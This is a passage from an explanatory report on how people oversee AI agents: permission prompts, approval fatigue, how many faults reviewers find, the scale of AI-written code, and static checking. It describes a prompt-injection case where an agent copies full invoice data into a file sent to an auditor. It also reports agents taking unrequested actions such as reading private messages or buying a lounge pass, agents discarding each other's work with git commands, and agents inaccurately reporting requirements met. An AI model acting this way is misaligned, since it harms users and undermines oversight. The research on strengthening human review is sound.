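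Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that more warnings would not solve the problem, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

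Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Perhaps careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve, and a readable program might do the same.

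*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. 48% said they read them carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how carefully people read.

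One practitioner complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants. If Michelle approves 50 emails in a row because she is in a hurry, software that learns from her clicks might stop prompting her to approve emails.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn from the prompt however carefully they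 read it.

Some users may switch from approving actions to watching for trouble. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, since the user can usually undo its changes, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

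### One program or many prompts?

An agent program could reduce the number of decisions a user has to make. Suppose the user's 100 daily actions belong to five tasks of 20 actions each, and the agent writes one program per task. The user then reads five programs instead of 100 prompts, and about one program in 50 contains a dangerous action. If they spend the same total time as they would at 16 seconds per prompt, they have more than five minutes for each program. Dangerous actions are no less common than before, but the user has time to read each program and less reason to dismiss it as routine.

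The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a description of a whole task. But users may reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they prefer another approach or realise on reading it that they asked for the wrong thing. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% said because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. If people reject plans for similar reasons, we can infer little from the 39% rate about how often they would notice a harmful step.

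Rejections based on preference are still encouraging, because a person usually has to read at least part of a plan to disagree with it. They also give users a reason to keep reading, since someone who wants to change two plans in five often benefits from reading them, while someone who reads permission prompts almost never does. But users may already be paying attention when they see a plan, such as at the start of a large job, so the same people might not read a program for every small task.

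A program has another advantage over separate prompts when a harmful action looks innocent on its own. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so even an attentive user might approve. If both steps appeared in one program, the user could see what the file contained.

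Hossain and colleagues tested how much this kind of context helps. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| User's instructions and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
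| Same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People made better decisions when they could see the earlier steps. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per display, this last improvement could be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers also had far more reason to concentrate than an ordinary user does. Most commercial products are at or near the top of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

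Reducing the number of prompts is not enough alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another first set general rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

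The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that set them blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the other group, so having fewer decisions to make did not make them stricter. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully random, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Setting the rules may also have made people feel protected.

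People can also approve a plan because it looks competent. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant that planned everyday tasks, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill, before carrying them out. Letting some participants edit the plans helped repair a few faulty ones, but it also made some good plans worse and did not make people better at judging which plans to trust. One participant found the planning difficult and mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine", though a couple clearly needed changes. Another thought the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see them as long as the job got done.

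One program per task therefore seems likely to get more attention than 20 separate prompts, if there are few programs and the user cares about the result. If an agent wrote a program for every small request and asked for approval 100 times a day, users would have the same reasons to stop reading as they do now, and they would have more to read each time.

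## How many faults do attentive readers find?

Programmers who check an agent's work with some care still miss many of its faults, and they usually feel sure of the result. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study of 36 people who could program in Python. It focused on silent defects, faults that cause no error message and pass the visible tests.

### Code that passes the tests

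Each participant did six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code straight into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on examples of their own, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The code had to pass some automatic tests before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

The researchers controlled what the agent wrote in six tasks. Its code was correct in two of them. In two others, the code failed the tests and included a comment that pointed to the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect. People readily dealt with the visible failures, but they resolved the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

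A user asked to approve an agent program only has to notice a fault, since they can reject the program without repairing it. In four more tasks people noticed the fault but failed to fix it, so they noticed it in 32 of 71 tasks, or 45%. Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they had far less time per decision.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Resolved |
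|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading in the list | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
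| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The defect that only one person resolved was a `<=` that should have been `<`. Results differed so much between tasks that the 39% average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

### The missing refund

In the billing task, an approved charge should add to a member's total, a refund should reduce it, and a cancelled charge should not count. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations. In simplified form, it would look something like this:

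```
for item in charges:
    if item.status == "approved":
        total[item.member] += item.amount
```

Every line here is correct. The fault is that no line subtracts refunds, and omissions like this were also what the marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study found hardest to notice. A reader can find it by going through the requirements and looking for the line that carries out each one. They can also run the code, but only some examples will help:

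| Example | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The second example is a sensible test of a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it. Only the third example reveals the fault, and the person still has to realise that the total should be zero to notice it.

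The researchers traced how far people got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect:

- In 6 tasks, they relied on the required tests alone.
- In 23, they checked further but only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, they examined a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the actual fault.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the fault but did not see what it meant.
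- In 4, they recognised the fault but could not fix it.
- In 26, they found the fault through a check aimed at the right requirement, and fixed it.
- In 2, they fixed it without a check of that kind, at least once by reading the code directly.

People went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, and most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. One participant ran only the test cases and the required check: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others had the agent write extra tests. This can help, but it relies on the agent that just made the mistake to work out what might be wrong.

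After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants resolved then rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they more often recognised the fault when they did. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant concluded from the results that there might be "a trap in the questions". Few users are promptly told which faults they missed, so the first-round figure is probably closer to the rate in ordinary work.

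### Confidence against accuracy

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, and seeing their results after the first round barely changed it.

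Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect but missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they resolved. So a person's sense of having checked less than usual may be a useful warning, even though their confidence is not.

Programmers were just as overconfident when they judged a single line of code. Universalis, the language Meijer designed for non-programmers, lets the model write post-conditions, which state what must be true after a program has run. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers conditions of this kind. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. Their confidence averaged about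 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The faulty condition that was hardest to spot was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function returns a single 1. The faulty condition required the 1 twice, because the first list contains it twice. Only 10% of the people who saw this condition realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct condition for the same function accepted it.

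Adding an English explanation did not improve accuracy overall. People judged 54% of cases correctly when the explanation left out part of the condition, and 63% with no explanation. That gap may be due to chance, but the incomplete explanations did make people more confident than having none. An agent that puts an incomplete summary beside its program could therefore make readers more confident without making them more accurate.

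### An interface for following an agent's actions

Perhaps people would find more faults if the display told them what to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser and shows the user a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

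In the first, people used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. People spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Readers of agent programs could make the same mistake, since a sensible series of steps can contain one wrong value.

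The final interface therefore put the requirements and assumptions next to the record of actions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The assumptions were choices the agent had made without asking, such as picking the most common of several dog breeds. Clicking an item showed the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display, and half of the answers were wrong.

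When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface, 13 of 24. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, and the whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the old one.

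People who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. An agent that fills in its own checklist could easily make the same mistake. But with only 12 participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

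### What inspectors found before AI

For about fifty years, software companies have measured how well people find faults. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal inspection method that IBM had developed. A team of about four people prepared separately and then met. One of them explained every piece of logic in their own words while the others looked for errors, using checklists of common mistakes. A trained moderator kept the team from discussing solutions. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that.

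At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of this kind found 82% of the known errors in a program of 4,439 statements. The true rate could be lower if some errors were never found, but no more turned up during acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The figure comes from one program and includes errors that the team caught in the design before anyone wrote the code.

Fagan's method was slow. For operating-system code, he allowed an hour of preparation for every 125 lines and an hour of meeting for every 150. At that pace, four people would spend almost six person-hours on a 100-line program. Reading code for business applications went several times faster, but it still took far more effort than a user will put into reading an agent's program for sorting receipts.

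Later results were usually lower. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, found that inspections caught 34% of defects on average, with results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. Testing caught about 50%. These averages weight small experiments and large industrial studies equally, so the range is more informative than the 34%.

Modern code review is less formal, and finding faults may not be its main benefit. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over code review. It cites research concluding that reviews at Microsoft did not find deep logic errors and were more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

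Spreadsheets are a closer comparison for Universalis, which Meijer aims at Excel users. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60% of the errors. In another experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Each of the three hardest was found by fewer than one in ten developers, and nobody found all 14.

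Errors also survive in spreadsheets that companies already use. Intensive audits of 85 of them, most by commercial auditing firms, found errors in 94%. Panko reports that every study of people's confidence in their spreadsheets has found them overconfident. He attributes this to the fact that people remember the errors they corrected but can't know how many they missed.

### What helped people find faults

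Readers tended to find more faults when they took longer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they recognised and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault, so the comparison exaggerates the value of slow checking. Kaufman and Murali avoided this problem because their participants had nothing to fix. People who correctly rejected a faulty condition took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Unhurried inspections also found more in older studies of code, with errors in 2.0% of lines compared with 1.3% for hasty inspections, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), which discusses how companies should check their spreadsheets.

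People can work out what to check by returning to the requirements. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* noticed that the code was required to ignore capital letters, but the supplied example did not test this. The participant tested it, and the code failed. Ten programmers who thought aloud for Kaufman and Murali did well on conditions that they could compare with the description clause by clause. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

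Running their own examples helped readers most when the examples tested a specific requirement. Agent programs are harder to test this way, because running a program that deletes receipts would delete them. If Michelle had a list of the receipts the program would delete, she could add a receipt she needs for her tax return and see whether it appears on the list.

People can also find faults well by reading a program without running it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults by reading and by two kinds of testing. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing. Their reading method was demanding. They worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into an account of the whole, and only then compared that account with the specification.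 The students did no better by reading than by the better of the two testing methods. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found, so overconfidence may depend partly on how people check.

Studies disagree on whether experts find more faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so different results on a few tasks would change these figures a lot. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes earlier research in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changes to the review process hardly mattered. But Kaufman and Murali found no link between experience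 and accuracy, and Panko cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster but did not find more errors. General experience may matter less than knowing what the program should do.

Adding readers also helps, but less than it would if they found errors independently. In an experiment by Panko, people working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. Three people who each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error would together find 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) compared seven methods of finding program errors, using 59 experienced professionals as subjects. In the most effective methods, two people tested the program separately and then pooled their findings.

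A recent failure can also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger study.

### Faults that nobody planted

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many faults there are, so they usually plant them. This makes faults far more common than they are in normal use, which gives people more reason to look for them. Four of the six tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* began with faulty code, and half of the answers in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were wrong.

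Planted faults may also differ in kind from natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students wrote requests from which a language model generated code. If the code was correct, the system inserted a small bug. Students usually had to fix these bugs by hand, and they succeeded on their next attempt more often than when the model's own code was faulty. The natural faults often arose because the request was wrong or incomplete, so students had to rethink what they had asked for. Students learned from tests that the code was wrong in both cases, so the study doesn't show which kind of fault is easier to notice. But the detection rate for planted bugs may be a poor guide to how often people notice that a program carries out a wrong or incomplete request.

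Records of real work can show that people miss natural faults, but not what share they miss. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers and examined logs of their conversations with the models. The researchers most often checked code by running it and looking at the output. They were usually confident they would catch errors, but the logs contained several cases where the model had introduced unintended behaviour that could have affected their scientific results.

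Nineteen of the 20 developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) also mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to spot by inspecting the code. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), all but one had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read generated code more carefully reported this less often, but they may have been better programmers or worked on easier code. On the other hand, people who read less carefully may never have discovered some of their bugs.

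## What happens when the procedure is long or complex?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers noticed fewer than half of the silent defects, even though the tasks were short. Longer and more complex procedures add four difficulties. There may be too much text to read. The program may have more possible runs than anyone can consider. The effect of a line may depend on earlier lines and on outside data. And some programs, even ones only a few lines long, behave in ways that nobody can foresee.

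### More lines than anyone can read

Agents can now write code much faster than people can inspect it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. GitHub also rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. The result was 800,000 lines, according to Toub (2026) in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, and the work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

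Fagan's inspection rates suggest that a team of four would need 4 × (L/125 + L/150) person-hours to read a program of L lines thoroughly. Huxiu's *AI编程工具催生“代码大爆炸* (2026), a Chinese article about the surge in AI-written code, gives a much faster rate of 1,000 lines in about 40 minutes, or 1,500 an hour. The article gives no source for this figure, so the results in the last row are only rough.

| | Bun | Copilot's software |
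|---|---|---|
| Lines | 535,496 | 800,000 |
| Time the rewrite took | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Four-person inspection | 31,400 person-hours (about 16 working years) | 46,900 person-hours (about 23 working years) |
| One person at 1,500 lines an hour | 357 hours | 533 hours |

Even at the faster rate, someone reading day and night could not have finished Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days. The actual review would have taken longer, because the change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. GitHub would have needed about 80 full-time inspectors to keep up at Fagan's pace.

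Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all of GitHub's 800,000 lines, although Toub's teammates reviewed the work. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which made more than a million checks, and on reviews by other copies of Claude, which were told to look for reasons each change was wrong. Sumner also read a lot of the new code alongside the original. When the same problem kept appearing, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when Claude started writing long comments to justify workarounds, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

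The translation introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of the faulty lines was:

```
Zig:   assert(add_to_graph(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_to_graph(file) == expected)
```

In Zig, this line adds a file to a list and checks the result. Rust does the same in builds for testing but leaves the line out of builds for users, so in those builds Bun never added the file. Someone comparing the two lines would probably consider the translation faithful, and more time would not have helped unless they knew this rule about Rust.

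Few office tasks need this much code. But even a 1,000-line program would take Fagan's team about 59 person-hours to review, or a fast reader 40 minutes, and Michelle is unlikely to spend even 40 minutes on a request that was meant to save her time.

Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, withdraws earlier advice to review every line of AI-written code. Osmani now thinks careful reading is only one way to review a change, though every change still needs a person who "owns the decision" to release it. Bau (2026), who studies neural networks, calls the lack of code review an "emblematic AI interpretability problem". A program that nobody has read is opaque in practice, as a neural network is, but software can still search and test it, and a person can read the parts that matter most.

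### Twenty choices and a million paths

A short program can have more possible runs than anyone could consider. Suppose Michelle's agent writes a program that sorts her mail using 20 yes-or-no rules, such as whether the sender is a colleague and whether the message has an attachment. If every combination of answers is possible, a single message can take any of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths through the program. At one second per path, checking them all would take about 12 days without a break.

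Readers of a program with 20 yes-or-no rules don't usually check every combination of outcomes. If no rule affects any other, they can check both outcomes of each rule separately, for 40 cases. Checking every pair of rules as well adds 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 cases. But readers first have to work out which rules affect each other. For example, one rule might move hotel receipts to a folder called Travel, and another, much further down, might delete everything in Travel that is more than 30 days old. Each seems sensible alone, but together they delete a receipt that the user needs for a tax return.

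The arrangement of the choices matters as much as their number. If the 20 rules are checked in order and only the first match applies, there are just 21 possible outcomes, including no match. Software can sometimes prove a fact about all the paths at once, but a person reading without such software benefits greatly from the simpler arrangement.

### What earlier lines leave behind

The effect of a line also depends on the program's state, meaning the contents of its variables, files and folders when the line runs. Suppose the agent backs up Michelle's receipts before deleting them:

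```
copy_all(from="Receipts", to="Backup")
delete_all(folder="Receipts")
```

The second line is safe only if the first one worked. If the backup folder is full and `copy_all` skips some messages without reporting an error, the program deletes the only copies of those messages. It also deletes any receipt that arrives between the two steps. Michelle can't tell from the program's text whether either will happen.

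Agents that share a workspace can change its state for one another. Early in the Bun translation, one copy of Claude ran `git stash`, which sets aside unfinished changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores the most recently stashed changes, and then `git reset HEAD --hard` discarded unfinished work. A programmer working alone might reasonably use any of these commands, but they interfered with other agents' work, so Sumner had to ban them.

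An agent that writes a program before running anything has to guess some of the state. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written instructions for various tasks and had it turn them into reusable programs without a trial run. For 32 of the 84 tasks, a program visibly failed, and for another 10, a program gave a wrong answer with no error message. Ni and colleagues found that such programs were brittle because they relied on wrong assumptions about values that appeared only at run time. To spot these mistakes in advance, a reader would have had to know the environment better than the model did. After a visible failure, the model went back to the original instructions and chose its own actions, so someone who had approved the program would not have read those actions.

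### Short programs that nobody can predict

The program below takes a positive whole number, `n`, and repeats a simple rule until it reaches 1. Then it sends a report.

```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3 * n + 1
send_report()
```

Starting from 6, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is named after the mathematician Lothar Collatz. For more than eighty years, nobody could prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Anyone can follow these four lines, but they would have to settle that question to be sure the program will send its report for every `n`.

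There is also a limit on what anyone can determine about programs in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. So no algorithm can always determine whether a program will send an email. If one could, we could take any program that sends no email, add `send_email` after its last step, and run the algorithm on the result. The new program sends an email exactly when the original stops, so the algorithm would also determine whether the original stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can always do.

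Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. He showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. These functions include ones that give no answer for some inputs because the program never stops.

This theorem concerns what programs compute rather than their text, so software can still search any program for the word `send_email`. It rules out a method that works for every program, but a person can still find the answer for a particular one, as Michelle did with her three lines. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by rejecting some harmless programs along with the harmful ones. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so such questions are decidable in principle, but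 there are usually far too many states to search.

In *How Should We Talk to AIs?*, Wolfram argues more broadly that even simple programs can be unpredictable. In cellular automata, for example, a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of cells and can produce extremely complicated patterns. He expects AI to use programs that machines discover by searching through many possibilities, and argues that there is no reason to expect people to understand them. Language models, however, learned from code that people wrote, and much of the code they write for office tasks is familiar.

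In everyday programs, unpredictable behaviour is more likely to come from a loop that runs until something succeeds, such as the one that repaired Bun until its tests passed. A reader could understand that rule immediately, but could not have known which changes the agents would make, or that they would need two days to reduce the failing test files from 972 to 23. A limit on the number of rounds would at least guarantee that such a loop ends.

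### Checking one part at a time

Programmers manage complexity by dividing a program into modules, parts that exchange only a little information. If Michelle's 20 rules fall into four modules of five rules each, every module has 32 paths, so there are 128 to check instead of a million. This works only if the reader can ignore what happens inside one module when checking the next.

In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, Danjou describes using this approach to translate a command-line tool from Python. Each part was a few hundred lines long, short enough to review in one sitting. Danjou thinks the model could have written all the code in a few days, but the job took about three weeks. The old program remained in use, so Danjou's team could check the new code by running both versions and comparing the results, without relying on the model to decide what was correct.

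Dividing the work does not guarantee small parts. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub translated one component per pull request. InfoQ counted 128 pull requests, so they averaged more than 6,000 lines of finished code each. Smaller parts can still arrive too quickly to review. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers used agents to produce about a million lines in five months. They merged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, averaging roughly 670 lines each. At Fagan's preparation rate, each engineer would have needed almost 19 hours a day to read their share.

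Some faults arise only when parts are combined. Bun keeps long file names in blocks, and the original program allowed 2,048 names per block, or 8.4 million in total. The translation used a temporary block size of 64, which lowered the total to 270,272. Some real projects reached this limit, which triggered an error elsewhere in the code and crashed Bun. The original had the same error, but its higher limit made the error much harder to reach. A reviewer who checked either part alone might have missed the problem, because the old error could seem harmless and the reviewer might not have known that anything depended on the number 64.

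A reader who knows both sides of an interface can sometimes find such a fault. In another part of Bun, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library closes connections slightly later, so it would have used the freed memory. One of the Claude reviewers caught this before release. It received only the changed lines, but it could draw on what it had learned about the library in training.

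### Languages without general loops

Another approach is to prevent the agent from writing programs that are hard to analyse. Universalis, for example, leaves explicit loops out of the language. If a language allows only fixed steps and finite lists, every program will finish as long as its tools do. The Collatz program can't be written in such a language, because nobody can say in advance how many steps it will need.

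Some questions remain undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to finish. For example, a program might ask the user for a number, run another program for that many steps, and send an email if the other program has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but deciding whether any number would lead to an email requires solving Turing's halting problem. The restriction also doesn't make programs shorter or reduce the number of branches.

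Anything the language can't express has to happen outside the program the user reads. If Michelle wants her agent to keep looking for a cheaper flight until it finds one, and the language has no loops, the designer might add a tool called `wait_for_price`. Michelle would then see one simple line, but not the loop inside the tool or any limit on how long it runs, which she might want to inspect.

### Functions that people review once

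GitHub Next's Agent Functions proposal would spread the work of inspecting a function over the many programs that use it. If an expert spends ten hours reviewing a function that agents use 10,000 times, the review takes less than four seconds per use. GitHub Next argues that single-purpose functions are also easier to review than traditional software libraries, and that enforced privileges limit the damage a bad function can do.

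The user then sees only the function's name and has to trust the earlier review. Even a thorough review may not determine what a function will do on a particular occasion, because the function can contain a language model. The registry can also hold several versions of a function that do the same task, and programs can switch to a version that performs better, so the code behind a program might change while its text stays the same. To rely on the earlier review, the user would need to know that the program still runs the version the expert reviewed. If the expert missed a fault, every program that uses the function will have it.

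### Reading the trace instead

Someone who reads the trace after a run no longer has to consider a million combinations or guess what was in a folder. But the trace may be much longer than the program. A two-line loop that deletes 10,000 messages produces at least 10,000 entries.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested whether people could use traces, which often run to hundreds of lines, to find out why coding agents had failed. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failures. For one they had only the raw trace, for another they also had an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and for the third they had a structured report with a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes. The table shows how often they found the cause and the average time they took to understand the failure.

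| What people saw | Developers | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 42% in 8.4 minutes | 18% in 12.8 minutes |
| Trace and general explanation | 68% in 5.2 minutes | 52% in 7.1 minutes |
| Structured report | 89% in 3.0 minutes | 76% in 4.2 minutes |

Everyone knew that the agent had failed, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a problem in an ordinary trace. The failures also came from small programming exercises, and in 18 of the 32 that Joshi collected, the agent had run out of attempts.

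The reports also gave the cause, so people could score well by repeating what they had read. A language model classified each failure before writing the explanations, and it classified 26 of the 32 correctly. Developers rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 with the report and 3.2 with the raw trace. If the report gave the wrong cause, that extra confidence would make the mistake harder to correct.

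A trace can also help an agent write a more reliable program for the next run. Ni and colleagues had an agent complete each task once in the usual way, then turned the trace into a reusable program and tested it in a sandbox. When the agent repeated the same 87 tasks, it did about as well as before but used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8. Such a program would rely less on guesses about the environment, and a user could inspect it before the second run. The first run would still happen without a program to read.

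## Can a machine check the program, and what is left to read?

To keep agents safe, Meijer relies on an automatic check in a procedure he calls "generate, verify, then execute". The model writes the whole program, then a checker compares it with a specification of what the program must or must not do. The interpreter runs the program only if it passes. This is static checking, because the checker analyses the program before it runs.

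The checker needs the program, the specification and a description of what each tool does. It doesn't need information about the model or why the model wrote the program. If the program fails the check, the system can discard it or return the error to the model for another attempt.

### Two files and an asterisk

In Meijer's deletion example, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes `delete_file("*.txt")`. Suppose the folder also contains notes.txt. An obvious specification would be:

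1. After the run, foo.txt and bar.txt do not exist.

According to its description, `delete_file` leaves no file that matches the pattern. Both names match `*.txt`, so the checker can prove that both files will be gone. The program passes, and running it deletes notes.txt too. The checker made no mistake, because the specification didn't require the program to keep notes.txt.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. A description of what an action changes leaves open what stays the same. The remedy is to add a frame condition:

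2. Every other file that existed before the run still exists.

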